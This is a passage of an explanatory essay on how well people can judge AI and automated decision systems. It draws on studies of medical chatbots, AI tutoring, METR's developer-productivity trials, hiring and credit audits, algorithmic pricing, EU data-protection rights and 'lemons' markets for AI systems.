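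Participants missed more relevant conditions when they chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' judgement added very little.

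Participants were more confident when they chose the right response than when they chose the wrong one, so some of them could partly tell whether they were right. One person deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

Satisfaction was a worse guide to results than confidence was. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they named fewer relevant conditions. Users of the other two models showed no such difference. The control group hadn't used a chatbot in the study, so the comparison may partly reflect the novelty of trying one. It still suggests that a provider can gain recommendations even if its chatbot helps people no more than a search engine would.

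Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. They were unsure whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what its users get from it.

Tests of ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, suggest that users may still encounter serious errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found its recommendations not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that when a scenario mentioned friends or family who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted mostly towards less urgent care. These error rates may reflect the test as much as the product, since *Evaluation format, not only model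 capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose the questions also affects the results. The tests involved no patients, so they don't show how many people would have noticed the errors.

### Practice and exams

A pupil who practises maths with a chatbot can see within minutes how many exercises they have finished. But they are practising for an exam, where they will have to solve problems alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when pupils do well in practice without learning the material.

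The trial involved nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and other traditional resources. Pupils did better in practice with the AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study, reports that when the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

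Many pupils had used GPT Base to get answers, and copied them even when they were wrong. PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between how much pupils thought they had learned and how well they did. Pupils can make this mistake even if the chatbot doesn't flatter them. Before they had a chatbot, they had relied for years on finished exercises as a sign of what they could do. That is normally a good sign, but not when something else does the exercises for them.

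A more accurate model would give pupils fewer wrong answers, but they would still miss the practice of solving problems themselves. The comparison with GPT Tutor is more encouraging because it suggests that the design of the tool matters more than whether pupils use AI at all. However, pupils couldn't have used their practice scores to choose between the designs, since they did better in practice with either one. They would have had to try a few problems without the chatbot, which any pupil can do before the exam.

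### Results that users can check

Users should be much better judges when they can test the result themselves. A programmer can run the code an assistant has written, and a traveller can check a booking confirmation for the right hotel, dates and price. Training on approval should also work better for such tasks, because people will give a bad rating to code that crashes. Similarly, people's estimates in the dot-counting experiment improved once they learned the true numbers.

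Sharma and colleagues found that the risks they studied were concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health rather than technical work. This fits the idea that checking protects users, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because their definition of these risks covers moral judgements and personal decisions, which rarely come up in technical work.

Even an easy check covers only part of what matters. Code can pass every test its user runs and still fail on 29 February. A traveller can see that they have a room, but not whether an equally good one was available for less. Someone who uses AI to save time can see that the work is finished, but not how long it would have taken without AI.

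METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this last gap in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach (2026) points out that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. On these figures, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developer thought it had taken about 48.

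The developers were experts who could test every line of the code, so their mistake shows that checking the output helps little when the benefit is not in the output itself. But the 19% figure is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

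METR considers even these results unreliable, and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

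Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a later survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been more realistic than the others, or the earlier result may have made them too cautious.

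Time savings estimated from records of the work can also overstate the benefit of AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with an AI agent. METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the real benefit, partly because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't create ten times as much value. For example, people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

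A developer could copy METR's method by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then recording the time, but one participant's share of the study's tasks would be too few to show whether AI was making them faster or slower. The interval for all 47 new developers together ran from 15% less time to 9% more. With an equal share of those tasks, one developer's interval would be about √47, or nearly seven, times as wide on a logarithmic scale, running from roughly 60% less time to more than twice as much.

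## Decisions about people: what a single case cannot show

Developers can test whether AI saves them time by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, then recording how long the task takes. Job applicants can't test an employer's software like this because they apply once and get one answer, often without a reason, from a system that somebody else chose.

Rejected job applicants, like refused borrowers, can't judge the system by whether they got what they wanted. They can legitimately expect it to judge accurately who can do the job and to treat applicants equally, but they can't tell from a single rejection letter whether it does either.

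### Losing under a fair rule

People can accept a rule under which they may lose. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* that an organisation may subject people to a decision system only if this is allowed by principles that everyone affected could reasonably endorse. An applicant who badly wants a job could reasonably endorse a rule that gives it to the best candidate, but not one that rejects them for no good reason.

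*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness, distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision, following Creel and Hellman. An organisation may apply its rules inconsistently, so that two people with the same record get different answers. Or it may consistently apply a rule that serves no purpose, like a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's trainers. Private companies are often legally free to do either, but the chapter argues that they owe people a justification when the stakes are high, even if a rejected applicant can try another employer.

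Rubel and colleagues apply their test to IMPACT, a system for scoring teachers in Washington, DC. The city dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a statistical model meant to isolate each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. But poverty also affects test results, and the share of pupils from low-income families ranged from nearly a quarter in the richest part of the city to 88% in the poorest. The American Statistical Association warns that such scores have large margins of error even with several years of data. Rubel and colleagues accept that the errors may have affected all teachers equally, but they still think the city wronged the teachers it dismissed, because nobody could reasonably endorse losing a job over such an unreliable measure.

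Suppose that half the variation in teachers' scores comes from real differences in their teaching and half from chance, that both follow a bell curve, and that the teachers with the lowest 5% of scores are dismissed. By a rough calculation, only about 40% of those dismissed would really be among the worst 5% of teachers. Nearly all the others would be below average, but so would almost half the teachers who kept their jobs. A dismissed teacher couldn't tell from their own score whether they were really among the worst 5%.

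Many people don't separate accuracy from equal treatment. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on insurance premiums, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants tended to see an unfair result as an inaccurate one. That is reasonable in everyday speech, but an auditor has to measure the two separately, because a lottery treats all applicants equally without identifying the good ones, and a system that is usually right can still make most of its mistakes about one small group.

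### One letter and two thousand applications

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. The software accepts 300 people from the first group and 200 from the second. Each applicant sees one decision, and the software rejects most applicants in both groups.

An applicant from the second group might think there is a 50% chance that the software works like this and a 50% chance that it accepts 25% of both groups. The software would reject them 80% of the time in the first case and 75% of the time in the second. A rejection should therefore raise their suspicion from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.75), or about 52%.

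An applicant from the second group learns only a little by comparing results with a friend from the first. If the friend got in and the applicant didn't, the applicant's suspicion should rise to about 56%. In 14% of pairs with one applicant from each group, only the one from the second group would get in, although the software accepts fewer people from that group.

An auditor who has all 2,000 answers can work out how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

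Standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The gap of 0.10 is about 5.2 times the standard error. If the software accepted both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million audits. A sample of about 290 answers from each group would still give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A person needs the same number of cases to tell a tool that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

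The gap doesn't prove unequal treatment, though. Suppose the software accepts 40% of applicants who have a certain qualification and 10% of those who don't, whichever group they belong to. If two thirds of the first group and one third of the second have the qualification, the groups' acceptance rates will be 30% and 20%. So the auditor also needs to know who has the qualification and whether the job requires it. To check accuracy, they would need to know how well people did the job, which nobody can observe for the applicants the employer rejected.

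Some faults are visible in a single case, mostly false facts and misapplied rules. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system for deciding whether ill people qualified for a carer paid by the state. On a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anybody who saw the form and knew the person could tell something had gone wrong. Similarly, a borrower can spot a repaid debt still listed in their credit file, and a benefit claimant can compare a decision with the published rules. But when software learns its rules from data, there may be no published rules to compare with, and a prediction can be bad even when all of the person's data is correct.

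### Decisions that nobody notices

When employers advertise jobs on a social network, software decides which users see each advertisement, and the users it leaves out have no output to judge. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. But the advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

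A woman who would have liked to work in forestry received no rejection, and nothing in her feed showed her that an advertisement was missing. The researchers could measure the difference only because Facebook gives advertisers statistics about who has seen their advertisements. The software's prediction that men were more likely to click on the lumber jobs may have been correct, but that doesn't help the women who would also have clicked.

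Patients assessed by an American health-care algorithm were in a similar position. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Other patients continued their usual care and had little reason to suspect that software had assessed them.

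The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care as a proxy for need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

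The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong, even with every patient's record. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also checked the algorithm against a better standard, how ill the patients were.

### Prices and pay that only one person sees

People usually don't see the prices that others are offered. For *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), the campaign groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union worked with Consumer Reports to test the grocery app Instacart. They had 437 volunteers in four American cities look up the same products from the same shop at the same time. About three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. At one supermarket in Washington, DC, volunteers saw prices from $3.99 to $4.79 for the same dozen eggs.

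A shopper who saw $4.79 could have judged it too much for eggs, but couldn't have known that it was more than other people were paying. Comparing the volunteers' prices showed that they differed, but not why. Instacart said the differences came from random tests and that it hadn't used personal data to set prices.

The reason for the price differences matters to shoppers. If prices vary at random, somebody who pays more for eggs this week will probably pay less for something else, and the differences should largely cancel out over a year. If the software uses a profile of each customer, the same people could pay more every time. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to follow the same shoppers over many purchases and check whether particular kinds of people kept getting higher prices. Instacart ended the tests within weeks of the investigation.

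Since November 2025, New York State has required companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Customers who read the notice learn that an algorithm was involved, but they still don't know whether it raised or lowered their price.

Pay can be just as hard to compare, because an Uber driver sees what a trip pays but not what the software would have offered another driver for it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in Britain, who had used their legal right of access to get their data from Uber. After Uber introduced a new dynamic pricing system in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers' average earnings before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 an hour to just over £19.

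At those median shares, the driver loses 80 pence on a £20 fare, which is easy to overlook. A driver might notice lower earnings over a year but put them down to traffic or to working the wrong hours. The combined records show that the fall was widespread. They are weaker evidence that the software caused it, because other things also changed in 2023, such as demand and the number of drivers. The researchers also recruited drivers with the help of Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' rights over their data, so the drivers who took part may have done worse than most.

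### When two people compare

People who can compare their results may still draw the wrong conclusion. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then reported that his limit was ten times his wife's.

The New York State Department of Financial Services responded by examining data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, had given similar results to men and women with similar credit records. The couples had assumed that spouses who share their money should get the same limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit history. A woman who has spent years using a card on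 her husband's account may have little credit history of her own, even if the couple owns everything jointly.

Complaints are also a selective sample, because couples with equal limits have nothing to report. Suppose 100,000 couples hold a card and, in one couple out of 200, innocent differences in credit history give one spouse a limit at least ten times the other's. If husbands and wives are equally likely to get the lower limit, 250 women could truthfully report that their husbands' limits are at least ten times their own, even though the bank treats men and women alike. Another 250 men could report the reverse, but their complaints would fit no familiar pattern and probably attract less attention.

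The complaints were still useful because they led a regulator to obtain the data. The regulator's finding shows only that the bank treated people with similar credit records similarly. A bank can do this and still lend women less if women have shorter credit records because of past discrimination or the way couples arrange their accounts.

### Individual rights in European law

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If it has made a fully automated decision about them with significant effects, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions with exceptions, for example when a contract requires an automated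 decision or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights in two cases about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to decide about a contract. Without this ruling, a refused borrower could have had nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency said it hadn't decided anything.

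In the other case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had actually used her data. The agency can't just hand over a complicated formula, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

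Suppose the agency tells her that she would have got the contract if she had earned €200 more a month. She can check whether it has her income right, and she knows what would have to change. But she doesn't know whether the agency would have scored a man with the same income differently, or whether people on her income are more likely to leave their phone bills unpaid.

Two newer laws also cover decisions that a human makes with the help of software. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It also requires platforms to look beyond single cases by evaluating the effects of their automated decisions at least every two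 years, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

| Right | Status in December 2026 | Help in judging one decision | Help in judging the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data and logic (GDPR, Article 15) | In force; changes under negotiation | Can reveal false data and the main reasons | Only if many people combine their data |
| Human intervention and challenge (GDPR, Article 22) | In force; changes under negotiation | Can correct a wrong decision | Little |
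| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Depends on high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 | Explains the software's role and the main elements of the decision | Little |
| Explanation, review and regular evaluation (Platform Work Directive) | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 | Can explain and correct a decision | Yes, if the evaluation is thorough |

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part about AI is already law, after the member states gave it final approval in June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.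 People may have trouble using Article 86 before then, because it covers only high-risk systems.

The part about the GDPR is still a proposal. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February. Final negotiations can't start until it does, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

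The Commission's original proposal would weaken both GDPR rights. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could claim that an automated decision is necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. Companies could also refuse an access request by arguing that the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection.

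*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study by Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to past disputes. In one dispute, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose certain data and explain some of its automated decisions. Under the proposal, Uber could have replied that the drivers were really collecting evidence for an employment dispute.

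In another dispute, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown that a human had meaningfully intervened. The study concludes that the proposal would have strengthened Uber's legal position by letting it argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with the drivers.

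The member states have softened parts of the proposal. In March, EDRi welcomed a first compromise for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but still wanted the whole package rejected (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a company must justify refusing a request. But a May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) counts a request as abusive if somebody makes it to harm court proceedings. A company might try to stretch this to cover a driver preparing a lawsuit. The May draft also still lets companies automate a decision that a human could make.

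Limiting the purposes for which people can request their data could weaken their ability to judge systems more than their ability to check their own files. A borrower who wants to correct a mistake in their credit record is clearly protecting their data. But when 258 drivers request their trip records to find out how Uber's software has changed their pay, the company has a much better chance of arguing that they want the records for a purpose other than data protection.

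### What people say they need

Rights are only useful to people who can act on them. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that Amsterdam's software had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The city had planned such a system, which would estimate the probability of illegal letting after somebody reported an address, but hadn't put it into use.

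Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and put things right. They wanted to discuss this information with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers, and to get support from the city and from other people the system had flagged. They also wanted to know who was responsible for the decision. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision takes cooperation and that individual appeals aren't enough.

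They also point out that people may want to challenge a system's goal, its data sources or the use of automation itself. An explanation of one output, such as the €200 that would have secured a phone contract, gives them almost no basis for doing so. The interviews can't show whether the help people asked for would have let them find real errors, because the case was imaginary. People who have never seen a system's overall results may also not think to ask for them.

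People often want a human involved. In three of Bosri and colleagues' four scenarios, participants preferred human decisions to automated ones. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 people judged different versions of the Amsterdam system. Participants thought that a human working with software was more capable and better intentioned than software alone. The more capable and honest they considered the decision-maker, the fairer they found the process. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software under human supervision.

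These studies measured how fair a process seems, not how many mistakes the human reviewer corrects. A reviewer can reassure people without improving the decisions, just as placebo controls can please the users of a news feed. Much like the applicant, a reviewer who looks at one file at a time can notice that somebody's income is recorded wrongly, but can't see that the software rejects too many people from one group.

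### Pooled data and outside audits

Combining cases can help even people who already know that a decision about them is wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led courts to convict hundreds of local postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years. Those who had taken nothing knew that the accounts were wrong, but they couldn't prove it, and many remember the Post Office telling them that nobody else had this problem. After finding one another, more than 500 postmasters, only a minority of whom had been convicted, sued together. In 2019 a judge ruled that the software could have caused the missing sums.

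Outsiders can also create the comparison that a single applicant lacks. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies and assigned the names at random. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications can't explain this gap, though they could explain the one in the example with 2,000 applicants. No real applicant could have detected such a small difference. However, the method takes up employers' time with people who don't exist, and it can't show who would have done the job well.

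Donated data avoids this deception but can badly distort the results. Suppose an employer accepts 25% of applicants in each of two groups, and rejected applicants in one group are three times as likely to donate their records as accepted ones. The acceptance rate among donors from that group will then be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 3), or 10%. If everyone in the other group is equally likely to donate, the rate among its donors will be 25%, and researchers will see a large gap that doesn't exist among all applicants. They can reduce this risk by following the same people over time, as the Uber study could, or by getting complete records from the company.

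Even with complete records, auditors can only compare groups if they know who belongs to which, so applicants may have to reveal their ethnicity or health to an organisation they don't trust, or let somebody guess. Small organisations also make too few decisions for a reliable comparison. With 50 applicants from each group instead of 1,000, a gap between 30% and 20% is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Regulators could combine the decisions of all employers who use the same software, but that would miss problems caused by the way one employer uses it.

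An audit requirement also has to bind companies that would rather avoid it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. But applicants can hardly report a missing audit if they don't know that the employer uses such software.

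Even after a perfect audit, a rejected applicant may not know whether their own rejection was a mistake. Suppose an auditor establishes that the two groups of 1,000 applicants were equally qualified, and that the software should have accepted 300 people from the second group instead of 200. It wrongly rejected about 100 of the 800 people it turned down in that group. Without more information, each of the 800 has a one in eight chance of having been wrongly rejected. The employer could reassess all 800 applications, but if it only corrects the software, the people it wrongly rejected will stay rejected.

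## Choosing between systems: whether users' judgements discipline providers

A listener who dislikes a music service can leave it, but a rejected job applicant can't switch to different software, because the employer chose it. Regulators who rely on market accountability are counting on dissatisfied users to leave. This works only if users act on their judgements as well as make them, and enough of them leave bad services to cost the providers money.

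### How bad products drive out good ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a market when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. His example was used cars, and Americans call a bad one a "lemon".

Suppose ten companies sell tutoring apps. Five apps are good and worth €20 a month to a pupil, and five are bad and worth €4. Pupils know this but can't tell which apps are which, so they will pay only the average value, €12. A bad app costs €2 a month per pupil to run. The good ones cost €8, €10, €11, €13 and €15.

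1. At a price of €12, the good apps that cost €13 and €15 lose money and close. Three good apps and five bad ones remain, and their average value is €10.
2. At €10, the app that costs €11 closes. The average value falls to about €8.57.
3. The app that costs €10 closes, and the average falls to about €6.67.
4. The last good app closes, and pupils pay €4 for a bad one.

All five good apps have gone, although each was worth at least €5 a month more to pupils than it cost to run.

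If pupils could recognise a bad app after a month, they would cancel it, and the good apps would keep their customers. The spiral is therefore a greater danger for one-off purchases and for credence qualities. A free service has no price that can fall, but its provider has a similar problem, because spending money on a quality that users can't perceive won't gain it any users.

### When markets for credence goods work

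Sellers do seem to take advantage of buyers who know less than they do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But they also proved that a market for credence goods can make experts honest at no cost, if three conditions hold:

- Customers are alike. They are equally likely to need the expensive treatment, and they value a cure equally.
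- A customer who gets a diagnosis stays with the same expert for the treatment, for instance because a second diagnosis would cost too much.
- Either customers can verify which treatment they received, or the law makes experts liable for treatment that isn't good enough.

Verification works through prices. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage €50 and a major one €250. If the garage charges €90 and €350, it earns €40 on a minor repair and €100 on a major one, so it will recommend the major repair to everybody. If it charges €110 and €310, it earns €60 either way and gains nothing by lying. Customers can work this out from the posted prices and avoid a garage that charges €90 and €350.

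Liability, by contrast, requires a garage to fix the car but doesn't stop it from doing a minor repair and charging for a major one. Customers expect this, so they compare garages only by the price of a major repair. The garage has no reason to do a major repair the car doesn't need, because it would cost more than a minor one and bring in no extra money.

Users of automated systems rarely meet these conditions. To infer the first garage's incentives from its prices, customers have to know its costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is "a very strong assumption". A listener can verify which song played, but doesn't know what the music service earned from it. Spotify pays a lower royalty on songs that labels promote through Discovery Mode, so it is in the same position as the first garage. A clothes service that earned the same amount on every garment would have no financial reason to steer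 customers towards expensive ones. Customers couldn't confirm that it earned the same amount, but a regulator could check the company's accounts without examining the software.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter later tested the theory on 936 people who played buyers and sellers. They ran 16 versions of the market, with and without liability, verification, competition between sellers, and a way for buyers to recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Liability made the market much more efficient. Verification helped little, if at all, although in theory it should be enough. Competition lowered prices and led to the most trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided cheap treatment that didn't solve the buyer's problem.

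Buyers in this experiment found out when their treatment had failed. When it succeeded, they couldn't tell whether it was more than they needed or, without verification, whether they had received what they paid for. Being able to recognise sellers made little difference. By contrast, Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found that both reputation and competition improved a market for experience goods, where buyers learn the quality after every purchase. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that competition disciplines sellers much better when buyers can see what they got.

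### Paying for a better ranking

Large platforms usually offer only one recommendation system, so users who dislike it can avoid it only by leaving the platform. Instead of banning platforms from favouring their own products, regulators could require them to offer a choice of algorithms, an idea that Francis Fukuyama and colleagues have promoted under the name "middleware". Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people would choose well.

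The experiment used lotteries instead of products because a lottery's value to a person can be calculated. To show their attitude to risk, subjects first said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing. Then, in each round, they picked one lottery from a list of ten, which all paid $10, $5 or nothing but with different probabilities.

One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the subject. The other, the platform's algorithm, first subtracted each lottery's average cost to the platform. For example, a cautious subject might value a guaranteed $5 as much as a lottery with a 50% chance of $10, a 29% chance of $5 and a 21% chance of nothing. That lottery pays $6.45 on average, so the platform's algorithm would rank the guaranteed $5 higher, saving the platform an average of $1.45.

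Subjects played ten rounds with each algorithm. They knew the algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and nobody told them what either did. They then received $1, which they could spend to change their odds of getting each algorithm for ten final rounds. Even odds were free, and each percentage point away from them cost two cents.

The 284 subjects in the analysis responded to the rankings, choosing the top lottery 44.6% of the time when the list was ranked for them and 21.3% of the time when it was ranked partly for the platform. The platform's algorithm cost them about $0.57 a round by their own preferences. On average, they paid $0.14 to raise their chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 57%, counting payments for the worse one as negative.

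The amount subjects paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm. Their gains, the time they had saved, their attitude to risk and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3% of the variation in payment. The most risk-loving subjects paid the most, nearly $0.40 on average, although the platform's algorithm hurt them less than it hurt people indifferent to risk. They were the smallest group, so their average is the least certain.

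Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the better algorithm was never worth its price. Only one round in the final set could count towards a subject's earnings, so somebody who spent the whole dollar got back about $0.29 on average. Anyone who cared only about money did best to pay nothing, whatever they had gained earlier. Even if such subjects had judged the algorithms perfectly, their payments wouldn't have tracked their gains.

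The experiment shows that people will pay for a better ranking without weighing the price against the benefit. On average they favoured the better ranking, and the experiment doesn't show that they can't tell which one is better. A proper test would need the better algorithm to be worth buying for some subjects and not for others. In a real market the choice might also be free, as it was on the film site, where three quarters of users never switched.

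### Picking an AI system from a pool

The subjects in Schleef's experiment had to learn about the algorithms from experience. A regulator could instead make providers publish information about quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in a simulated market for AI systems with 330 participants (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*).

Participants judged whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were fake, with ten rounds of each task. In every round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants earned money for each right answer and learned after every round whether the answer had been right. But each round had a new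 set of ten systems, so they couldn't stay with one that had answered correctly.

Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was a useful but imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored high on tests despite having learned from poor data. Another group, of 30 people, also saw a data quality score, so they could identify every lemon. The researchers tested this full disclosure only with nine lemons in the pool.

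| Lemons in the pool | Delegated decisions that went to a lemon, no information | With accuracy score | With full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

Without information, people picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance. The accuracy score helped participants get about 1.2 more answers right in ten when lemons were rare (three in the pool) and 0.8 more when they were moderately common (six). With nine lemons, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

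Erlei and colleagues suggest that people used the score less well when there were many lemons, but much of the decline comes from the score itself. With six lemons, two have high scores and so do all four good systems, so somebody who always picks a high score will get a lemon a third of the time. Participants did almost as well. With nine lemons, three have high scores and so does the only good system, so the same strategy gets a lemon 75% of the time. A high score then means very little, and participants should have relied on their own judgement.

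Participants without full disclosure delegated less when more of the systems were lemons, but they didn't adjust enough. They delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. Earlier studies suggested that people get about 55% of such decisions right on their own. A system picked at random would be right about 68% of the time with three lemons in the pool and 23% of the time with nine, so most people should have delegated almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Participants also overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates.

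With full disclosure, people could find a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. They may have overrated their own ability, enjoyed making the decisions, or distrusted AI after seeing that nine systems out of ten were bad. The experiment can't show which of these reasons applied, and people might delegate more if most systems were good.

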